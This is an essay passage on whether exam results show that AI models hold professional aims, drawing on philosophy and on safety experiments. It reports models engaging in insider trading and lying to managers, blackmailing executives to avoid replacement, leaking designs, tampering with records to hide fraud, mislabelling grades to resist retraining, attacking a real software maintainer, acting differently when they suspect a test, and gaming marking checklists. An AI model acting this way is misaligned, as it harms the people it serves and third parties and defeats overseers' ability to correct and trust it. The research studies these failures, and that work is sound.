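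Some entries in such lists may not involve AI. On 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief. The brief's author denied using generative AI to write the section containing them, and the court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, still listed generative AI as the system involved.

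In a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Varun Magesh and colleagues put a fixed set of questions to legal research tools designed to look up sources before answering, and checked every answer. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Those figures include answers that cited real cases for things the cases do not say. How many of these errors would reach a judge depends on how often lawyers read the cases before they file.

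## What an exam score can say about goals

The lawyers who cited invented cases in court presumably knew that citations have to be real, but they didn't check them. An exam can test whether a person or a model knows such a rule, but knowing the rule doesn't mean caring enough to follow it. The word "goal" makes this harder to discuss because people also use it for an immediate objective, such as answering question 14 correctly, which comes from the instructions and ends with the task. A goal in the fuller sense persists across situations. A professional aim, such as the patient's health, is a goal of this kind.

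A high score is good evidence that a model was trying to answer correctly during the exam, since a model that picked answers without regard to whether they were right would not get 97%. But the score is hardly any evidence that the model has a lasting goal or a professional aim.

1. Exam questions give credit for right answers and for nothing else.
2. Systems with very different lasting goals can all give right answers.
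3. If they pass equally often, a pass does not favour one of these goals over another.
4. Evidence about goals therefore has to come from situations where different goals lead to different actions.

The second step is the one open to doubt, because it would fail if a system needed good aims, or some concern for the subject, to do well in exams.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave an influential account of when a system has goals. He starts with three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. People work out what it ought to believe, given its position, and what it ought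 to want, given its purpose. They then predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. In chess, this can narrow a player's many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen likely ones.

For Dennett, a system really has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour reliably and in quantity. He excludes the lectern in his lecture room. Someone could correctly predict that it will stay put by supposing that it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, but this adds no predictive power because everyone already knew that it wouldn't move.

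Saying that a model has a professional goal does little to help predict its exam answers. Someone who thinks the model wants to protect its clients and someone who thinks only that it is good at contract questions would both expect it to get the next contract question right. Attributing the goal becomes useful when it predicts something further, such as the model warning a client who did not ask for a warning.

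Dennett's thermostat example shows how little a simple output can reveal about a system's goals. The thermostat seems to want a warm room, but the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As designers add more senses and more ways of acting, the device suits fewer other jobs, and it makes more sense to say that its states are about heat. A model that answers multiple-choice questions is close to the simple thermostat, because its output is a letter and people decide what to do with it.

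### A formula for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a certain outcome than by supposing that it acts at random. For a single decision with n possible actions, the measure is:

G = max over β of the average of [ln P(a) − ln(1/n)]

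P(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ e^(βU(a′))

Here a is the action the system takes, and U(a) is the expected value of that action for the suspected goal. The sum covers all n actions. β sets how strongly the imagined agent favours actions that serve the goal, and when β is zero, the agent chooses at random. Using the β that best predicts the system's actions means that a system can count as pursuing a goal even if it does so clumsily.

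Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, a difference of 0.19. The last two rows of the table apply the formula to an invented model that gets 97% of four-option medical questions right.

| Behaviour | Suspected goal | G | Highest possible G |
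|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time | Getting the cheese | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Mouse always goes to the cheese | Getting the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Model picks the right option 97% of the time | Right answers | 1.22 | 1.39 |
| The same model | The health of patients | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero because an answer about an imaginary patient makes no difference to a real one. All four options therefore have the same U, and the formula predicts a random choice whatever the value of β. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that a system never counts as directed at an outcome it cannot affect. They also caution that a low score may reflect missing evidence rather than a missing goal, so the zero provides no evidence about whether the model is indifferent to patients.

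The measure has to use outcomes beyond the model's own words. Any system that always gives the same response to the same input gets the maximum score for the "goal" of giving exactly those responses, so scoring a language model on its text reveals little. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable.

A further difficulty is that skill raises the score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with the best it could do with its own abilities:

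goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Two models can get the same exam score but differ in goal-directedness. Suppose both score 90% on a four-option exam, where guessing earns 25%. If the first could do no better, its goal-directedness is 1. If the second could have scored 98% with full effort, its goal-directedness is 65/73, or about 0.89.

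Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025. In one task, the models had to build the tallest two-block tower they could, using measurements that contained random errors. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could measure a block on its own, and used the results to estimate how tall a tower it should be able to build. Most models fell short, often because they took too few measurements, and encouragement helped only somewhat. These models are now old, but the distinction between what a model can do and how fully it uses that ability still matters for exams. Even a perfect result, though, would only be about how a model pursues a goal the researchers had assigned.

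In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. An observer can always describe a goal more finely. For example, a mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits the system. Dennett accepts that observers with different interests may attribute different goals, but he insists that whether their predictions succeed is a matter of fact. That is enough for practical purposes. A law firm doesn't need to settle every fine distinction about its software's goals, as long as it can tell concern for clients from a wish to please them.

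### Three systems that pass the same exam

Three systems that have learned the same law can give the same exam answer for different reasons. One might try to serve the client, another might seek the approval of whoever reads its answer, and a third might only produce the text most likely to come next. If an exam question described a woman whose builder damaged her wall seven years ago, in a place where she had six years to sue, all three would answer that she is too late. The second would do so because examiners approve of right answers, and the third because right answers usually follow exam questions.

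| Situation | Serves the client | Seeks approval | Completes text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question with all the facts | She is too late | She is too late | She is too late |
| She is eager to sue | Tells her she is too late | Encourages her | Replies in the spirit of her letter |
| She doesn't give the date of the damage | Asks for it | Gives the answer she hopes for | Assumes a typical date |
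| She wants a polite letter accepting a bad settlement | Warns her first | Praises the settlement | Writes the letter |

These reactions are part of the example, and a real model could be a mixture of all three. But the approval seeker is plausible. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) notes that sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, persists even though models have become much more capable in three years.

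Suppose that an observer starts out thinking the three kinds of system equally likely.

| | Serves the client | Seeks approval | Completes text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exam | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After a pass, if each kind passes 95% of the time | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After a pass, if the text completer passes only 60% of the time | 38% | 38% | 24% |

In the second row, every kind of system is equally likely to pass, so each likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass does not change how probable each kind is. In the third, the exam result is evidence against the text completer, but the ratio between the other two is still 1. A harder exam would not distinguish those two if it raised both failure rates equally. An exam on professional ethics would not distinguish them either, because the approval seeker has good reason to give the answer that the examiners consider ethical.

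### Playing chess for sweets

People can also perform an activity well without sharing its aim. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes a child who plays chess only because an adult offers sweets. The sweets give the child a reason to win, and to cheat whenever cheating would work. In time, the child may come to enjoy the game itself and try to excel at it. MacIntyre writes that a child who cheats at that point defeats "himself or herself" rather than the adult.

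He uses the example to distinguish external goods from internal goods. External goods, such as sweets, money and prestige, are attached to chess by social circumstance, and people can get them in other ways. People can get internal goods only by taking part in the practice, or one like it, and trying to meet its standards. *Missing the point?* (2026) lists a certain tactical awareness and strategic imagination as the internal goods of chess. In portrait painting, they include excellent portraits and the life of a painter.

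The child's legal moves might look the same before and after the change of heart. The difference would show when the adult left the room. A supervised exam is like the game with the adult watching, but it reveals even less about goals, because the right answer always earns the reward.

Unlike the child, who wants the sweets, a model need not want the reward that its developers use in training. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes the view that reward only updates the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without becoming a goal. The philosopher Leonard Dung, however, argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that if goals are simply patterns in behaviour, the reward does seem to determine a system's final goal. On either account, training that rewards right answers does not by itself give a model the aim that those answers serve in a hospital or a law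 office.

### Professional aims and caring about them

The physician and ethicist Edmund Pellegrino (2005) argues in *The "Telos" of Medicine and the Good of the Patient* that clinical medicine is partly defined by its aim. People with medical knowledge are clinicians only when they use it to heal a particular sick person. He divides the patient's good into four levels. The lowest is the medical good, which depends on technical skill. Above it are the good as the patient sees it, the good of the patient as a human being, and the patient's spiritual good. On this account, a blood transfusion may be medically right for a Jehovah's Witness and still violate that patient's highest good.

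Pellegrino extends the scheme to lawyers, whose clients need justice, and to teachers, whose students need knowledge. All these professionals deal with vulnerable people who have to trust them, so the professional's character is the "final safeguard". The virtues he lists include some suppression of self-interest. An ordinary exam can't test for this, because the answer that is best for the patient in the question is also best for the candidate.

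His account is contested. An international project at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, reached no consensus on the goals of medicine, and all but one of its contributors preferred to settle them by public discussion rather than derive them from the nature of medicine. But a profession that chose its goals by discussion would still want its members to pursue them when they weren't being tested.

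The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* explains that he was making a point about understanding language. Some stories make sense only to someone whose sense of self can be affected by guilt, shame or embarrassment. A translator who didn't understand why an incident was embarrassing could not translate an account of it properly.

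If Haugeland were right, the second step of the argument would fail, because only a system that cared about something could handle such stories, and good performance would be evidence of caring. But current models can explain why a remark is embarrassing or a compliment is faint. Either they care about something, or a system can do these things without caring. Few people would conclude from a translation that a model cares, and if caring isn't necessary, exam results are even weaker evidence of concern for a client.

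Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, made a similar distinction between reckoning and judgment in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Reckoning is the calculating ability that AI systems have. Judgment, in the University of Toronto's summary, is "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". In the abstract for *Reckoning and Judgment*, a University of Copenhagen talk that year, Smith predicted that reckoning systems would change the world but saw nothing in AI as then conceived that approached judgment. AI has changed a great deal since then, but more right answers would not refute him, because his definition of judgment requires a commitment as well as an answer.

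### Whether intelligence brings good goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent system could therefore devote itself to counting grains of sand. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as a very simple system with very complex goals, and he limits the thesis to what is possible, not what would be easy to build.

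His companion thesis, instrumental convergence, applies more directly to exams. It holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Passing a medical exam is like this for people, since it helps candidates who want to heal patients, get rich or please their parents. Because passing serves so many goals, it is poor evidence that a candidate has any particular one.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the orthogonality thesis holds only for a narrow, instrumental kind of intelligence. They argue that people can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons, and that a system with general intelligence should be able to do the same. Dung replies that such a system might be able to revise its goals but have no motive to do so. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips would expect to make fewer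 of them if it changed that goal. It could give the best available answers about what it ought to do without being motivated to act on them.

People do revise their goals, so this reply depends on AI systems differing from people in that respect, and Dung gives only tentative reasons to think they differ. The dispute matters less for exams, because someone who accepted Müller and Cannon's argument would still need evidence that a particular model reflects on its goals, and a model has no occasion to do so during an exam.

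Another objection, from moral philosophy, is that a sufficiently intelligent system would have some motivation to act morally. It assumes that there are objective moral truths, that such a system would know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without feeling some motivation to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards objective moral truths and 41% towards the link between judgement and motivation. He answers that the link restricts what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A professor could write excellent ethics papers and feel no pull to behave well. Those who accept the link would say that the professor's judgements were not sincere, but this would not change the papers or, presumably, the professor's exam marks.

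Other objections concern how intelligence develops. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is full of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Dung leaves open whether a system must have certain goals to learn a wide range of complex abilities. Evidence that it must would be the most serious threat to the second step of the argument. But even an intelligence that had to have values could lack the aims of medicine, because an organism's needs differ from a patient's.

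*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that language models' consistently high moral understanding makes them less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. It also notes that many examples of systems that learned the wrong goal involve very simple systems. Perhaps understanding and decent behaviour usually go together in the models that companies build. The orthogonality thesis can't rule this out, because the thesis is only that one can exist without the other.

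Developers might, for instance, train their best models harder both to answer questions and to help users. A high score would then be weak evidence of helpfulness, because it would suggest that the model had received more of both kinds of training. Someone who already knew how the developer trained the model would learn little more about its helpfulness from the score.

### Human candidates who want the money

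Many people sit professional exams for the salary, but that doesn't mean they can't be good doctors. Consultant360, a medical publication, quotes Plato's question of whether a physician in the precise sense is an earner of fees or a healer of the sick. Most physicians are both. Keith Breen notes, in a passage quoted in For Work / Against Work's *On MacIntyre*, that MacIntyre accepts that external goods are real goods and that practices need them to survive.

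Passing a professional exam is no better evidence of a person's aims than of a model's, which is one reason licensing bodies also check applicants' character and discipline misconduct. These measures work on people partly because people want things that come with a licence, such as income. Even a doctor who cares only about income has a reason to treat patients properly when tempted not to, because she could lose her licence. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model, but nobody can assume that this prospect deters it.

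Examiners also know roughly what human candidates are like in other ways, but a model with exam results like a person's does not necessarily choose goals as a person would. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both pass the CFA exams. Each could choose which goals to pursue. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept exploiting a single solution or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved similarly. This was a laboratory task, far from professional work.

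### Goal-like behaviour from long tasks

Capability provides some evidence about agency. An agent that spends hours on an assignment has to keep working towards the same result when a file is missing or a program crashes. Training that rewards success on such tasks will favour whatever habits lead to it. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that such training could produce goal-like behaviour, including attempts to gain power, even in a system that follows learned rules of thumb and has no explicit goal.

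Success on long tasks with unexpected obstacles is therefore better evidence than an exam score that a model holds a goal across situations. An agent that can do such tasks is also a step further from Dennett's bare thermostat, because it has more ways to find things out and act on what it finds.

It can still be unclear what goal a system is pursuing. When agents on APEX-Agents gave several answers to a question to get past the marking checklist, they were effectively pursuing a pass, which would not have helped a client. Dung mentions game-playing systems that learned to collect points by moving in circles. They were very good at getting the reward, but it no longer measured what their designers wanted.

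Examining a model's internal activity may help to identify its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a model that had to find its way across a grid. The researchers could recover a rough map from the model's internal activity, including its own position and the location of the goal, and its moves broadly fitted this map. However, the study did not involve an exam, and a location on a grid is much easier to look for inside a model than a goal such as serving a client's interests.

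### Reliable service without a motive

A cash machine pays out the right amount without any concern for its customers. Similarly, if a model always gave sound advice, a client might reasonably not care whether it had anything like devotion to clients. This argument is convincing for narrow, repetitive services. For example, a firm that uses a model to check dates in contracts needs to know the model's error rate but not its motives.

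The reply has less force for a whole profession, because being reliable across a profession requires much more. The model would have to advise well when the client is mistaken, when the truth is unwelcome, when a document is missing and when a shortcut would go unnoticed. A system that did all this would be achieving what is good for the client in varied circumstances and despite new obstacles. On a behavioural definition such as Dennett's, it would have the professional aim, whether or not it felt anything. Haugeland and Cantwell Smith would disagree, but that would not affect the client's case.

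So the reply removes the need to prove an inner motive but still requires evidence of conduct. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a goal might count as true, rather than spurious, if it still predicts behaviour when conditions differ from those already observed. Researchers can test this by putting a model in situations where following a rule it knows has a disadvantage. They can't test every situation in advance, so a stable aim would be valuable even to a client who cares only about results, because it would give some reason to expect good conduct in untested situations.

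## Experiments on whether models act on the rules they know

To find out whether a model follows a rule it knows, researchers have to both ask it about the rule, as an examiner would, and give it a task in which breaking the rule would help it succeed. Models have answered questions about professional rules well since 2023, but their conduct in such tasks has ranged from no misconduct to misconduct in every run.

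### Exams on professional duties

All but two US jurisdictions require future lawyers to pass a separate ethics exam, the Multistate Professional Responsibility Examination (MPRE), according to LawNext's *Generative AI Having Already Passed the Bar Exam* (2023). It has 60 multiple-choice questions, which typically describe what a lawyer did and ask whether the rules allow it. Here is an invented example.

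A lawyer receives a $60,000 settlement for a client on Friday. Her firm is short of cash, so she pays her staff with the money and replaces it on Monday, before the client expects it. Is she subject to discipline?

- A. No, because the client received the full amount on time.
- B. No, because she always intended to replace the money.
- C. Yes, because she used a client's money for her own purposes.
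- D. Yes, but only if the client lost interest on the money.

The answer is C, because lawyers must keep clients' money separate from their own.

LegalOn's *Generative AI Passes the Legal Ethics Exam* describes a 2023 test that used 500 sample questions in the style of the MPRE. GPT-4 answered 74% correctly. LegalOn, which sells contract software, estimated that this was 6% better than the average candidate. *Generative AI Passes National Lawyer Ethics Exam* reports that Claude 2 also scored above the approximate pass mark. The questions were imitations and the human average was an estimate, so the results are only approximate.

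Later models have done better on similar certification exams. In *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025) gave ten models four sample exams from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, covering US privacy law, privacy management, privacy technology and AI governance. The association keeps its scoring method secret, but about 85% correct is generally enough to pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 92.1% and GPT-5 91.3%. On the AI governance exam, which covers bias, responses to failures and human oversight of AI systems, every model except the smallest scored above the level that guarantees a pass.

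These scores are good evidence that the models know the rules, but whether they follow them has to be tested separately.

### A trader and a financial firm

*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, describes an early experiment on conduct in which GPT-4 traded shares for a fictional firm in a text simulation. GPT-4 read that the firm was doing badly, and its own search for promising trades failed. It then received a tip about a merger that was not yet public. It had been told that the firm's management disapproved of insider trading, but it acted on the tip in most runs. When it reported the trade to its manager, it hid the real reason about nine times in ten. It used the tip less often when the researchers reduced the pressure.

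In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Claudia Biancotti and colleagues at the Bank of Italy tested a situation similar to the exam question about the settlement. They asked models to play the chief executive of a financial firm who could misuse customers' assets to repay the firm's debts. After running a standard version, they varied the executive's attitude to risk, the expected profit and the regulations. The models differed widely in how often they misused the assets in the standard version, and most of the changes moved that rate in the direction economic theory predicts. Knowledge of the rule can't explain these effects, because it stays the same when the expected profit changes.

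The models in both experiments are now old. Biancotti's team also asked its models to play an executive, which may have encouraged them to imitate how one would probably act.

### Anthropic's blackmail and espionage scenarios

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models in 2025. Each worked as an email agent for a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the blackmail scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it with another AI system and that he was having an affair. In the espionage scenario, a rival company asked the model for confidential designs. Many versions also gave the model a main goal, such as serving American interests, and had the company abandoning that goal.

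Four of the models also took the AI governance exam. The table compares their exam scores with their conduct in 100 runs of each scenario.

| Model | AI governance exam | Blackmail, with goal conflict and threat of replacement | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaked designs, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9% | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 79% | 66% | 73% |
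| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.9% | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 84.8% | 10% | 1% | 19% |

The model with the highest exam score behaved worst in all three versions. Four models are too few to show that knowledge makes conduct worse, and a more capable model may just be better at noticing that it could use the affair. In separate cybersecurity tests, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but saw no clear link between cheating and capability. The table does show that an AI system can score high on an exam about overseeing AI and still behave very badly.

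In the control runs, which had neither the threat nor the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked information, in one run out of 100. The models therefore misbehaved when misconduct would serve an assigned goal or prevent their replacement, rather than at random or whenever they had the chance.

Some models wrote in their reasoning that the action was unethical and then took it, so ignorance doesn't explain the misconduct either. When Anthropic explicitly told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, the model's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. A similar instruction about confidential information reduced its rate of leaks only from 96% to 75%.

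### Training a model for the test

Newer Claude models do much better on this test. Anthropic says, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has received full marks. How strong this evidence is depends partly on how Anthropic trained the models.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several kinds of training, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4. The model initially misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three tests, including one for blackmail. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI system behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI system in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

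Training a model on near-copies of a test is like showing a student the exam questions in advance. It reduced misconduct on similar tests but did not improve results on other tests of conduct. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model hardly ever blackmailed anyone when tested. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training. Full marks on the blackmail test are therefore weak evidence of how Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the only released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies, behave in other situations. They are better evidence about later models, although those models' training data may include descriptions of the published scenarios.

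In a result more favourable to exam-like training, Kutasov and colleagues trained the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. This reduced misconduct about as much as the larger set of near-copies did, using about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. Learning to give good answers can evidently improve conduct, but the quality of the reasons mattered a great deal. The misconduct rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles more closely. A multiple-choice exam would not show which kind of training a model had received. The researchers also warn that a model may memorise the principles without internalising them.

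### A fraud and a biased grader

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from several developers in other simulations. In one, the model works on the laptop of a founder who is closing his company. The records show that he paid himself $35,000, and he wants investors to accept a final figure that leaves this payment out. After several routine requests, he asks the model to tidy up the records. The table shows how often each model created or changed a record in a way that could hide evidence against him.

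| Model | Runs with tampering, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 |

The differences between the highest and lowest tampering rates are too large to be chance, but 20 runs can't establish that a model is safe, because a model that never tampered in those runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario mostly by trying it on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so other models might have tampered more often in a different version.

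GPT-5.5 failed in two opposite ways. In one run, it removed the payment from the records but refused to rewrite the board's minutes to show that the board had approved it. In another, it recognised the fraud and warned the company's lawyer and investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. Legal ethics exams test a lawyer's duties not to help a client commit fraud and to be very careful about revealing a client's secrets. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, GPT-5.5 should have refused, without secretly helping either side.

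Another experiment tested whether models would grade fairly. They read transcripts in which an AI had refused an ethically doubtful instruction, such as one to help run a surveillance system, and had to say whether the AI had followed its instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when told that "non-compliant" labels would be used to train such refusals out of future models, compared with 3.3% when told that "compliant" labels would have this effect.

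The transcripts were the same in both cases, so the grader's answer to a simple question depended on what it expected people to do with the answer. Some Claude models acknowledged the correct label in their reasoning before giving the wrong one. A stricter definition of compliance helped, and Opus 4.8 then gave the correct label in 92.2% of cases. Four models from other developers gave the wrong label between 1.1% and 14.4% of the time under the original definition. But the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the comparison between developers is not fair.

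### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the test deliberately allowed internet access and that the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

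During the test, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If this was an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation with no internet access. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary and works from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

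| Summary given to Mythos 5 | When asked | When left to continue |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 additions | Began to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope | Kept attacking |
| 16 additions | Usually said so | Attacked in every run |
| 16 additions and an order not to attack | Not reported | Attacked in 3 of 25 runs |

Mythos 5 could therefore give the right answer about an action and still take it. The explicit order worked much better than the facts, though not completely. Professionals usually get no such order. A lawyer who learns that she has received the other side's documents by mistake has to recognise for herself that a rule applies.

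Asking the question may also change what the model considers. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people. An ethics exam, like the researchers' direct questions, tells the candidate that there is an ethical problem. Without such a prompt, a model working on a difficult task may not consider the problem at all.

When Mythos 5 did explain why the maintainer must be simulated, its reasons were often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the invalid reasons the researchers found supported continuing the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete assigned tasks. They admit that their evidence for this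 cause is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

All the models in this part of the study except Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between the seven models' answers and their actions depends on the question, however. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, there was clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

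The researchers then ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Each model had a permitted target and an opportunity to attack someone else.

| Model | Runs with a full attack attempt | Main reason given for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
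| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5. GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it thought an attack would not work. Its record may reflect its capability more than its propensity to attack. A method from Everitt and colleagues might help separate the two. In their tower-building experiment, they used a model's results on subtasks to estimate how well it could do on the whole task. If GPT-5.5 could carry out every step of an attack in isolation but still never completed one, inability would be a poor explanation.

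### Staged dilemmas, role-play and instructions

A test of whether a model keeps to a rule has to make breaking the rule attractive, but critics can reasonably object that researchers build these situations to produce misconduct. Anthropic wrote its blackmail scenario so that honest persuasion seemed to have failed and nobody else could step in, and it revised the scenario to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave. The 96% rate therefore doesn't estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office, and Anthropic knew of no real case at the time. The rates still show that a model's good conduct has limits, and the controls show some of the conditions under which it fails.

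The models may also have been playing a part. Language models learn from a lot of fiction, and an email agent that discovers an affair minutes before its own shutdown resembles a character in a thriller. Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI system in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Role-play may therefore explain much of the misconduct, but a company whose agent could send real emails could still be harmed.

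The effect of an assigned goal varied between models. Without one, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero, while Claude Opus 4's fell only from 96% to 86%. Employers also give people targets, and professional duties matter most when they conflict with a target. However, neither Anthropic nor UK AISI tested human professionals in the same scenarios, so their results don't show whether people would behave better.

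The objection that the scenario was staged mostly doesn't apply to the July incident, because nobody had designed it as a test of conduct. But the model was working on a hacking challenge, which required it to attack something, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to other kinds of work.

### Models that suspect a test

A model can behave well because it thinks someone is testing it. Anthropic examined this by telling Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. In 500 runs of a scenario where it could blackmail an executive, the model concluded that it was in an evaluation in 64.8% and that the situation was real in 21.4%. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs it called an evaluation and 55.1% of those it called real. These figures suggest that tests can understate misconduct, but they don't prove that suspicion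 improved the model's conduct, because what a model writes may not reflect how it reaches a decision.

The measured rate of misconduct mixes two kinds of run:

measured rate = q × t + (1 − q) × u

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test but does so 40% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95% of runs, its measured misconduct rate is only 2%, and it has a 67% chance of getting through 20 runs without misconduct. A model that never misbehaves would always get through them, so a clean record in 20 runs has a likelihood ratio of just 1.5 in favour of the better model. If neither model ever suspected a test, the ratio would be more than 27,000.

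An exam on professional ethics is the extreme case, because q is close to 1. Witherspoon and colleagues even told the models in the prompt that they were taking a high-stakes exam. The models' answers therefore provide almost no information about u, the rate that matters to a client.

In only 2% of runs on UK AISI's new scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct, but Anthropic's later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

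A model can also suspect that its surroundings are fake without realising that its conduct is being judged, and this may make it less careful. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack real people. However, this belief is generally a weak excuse, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing him as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model writes that nothing around it is real.

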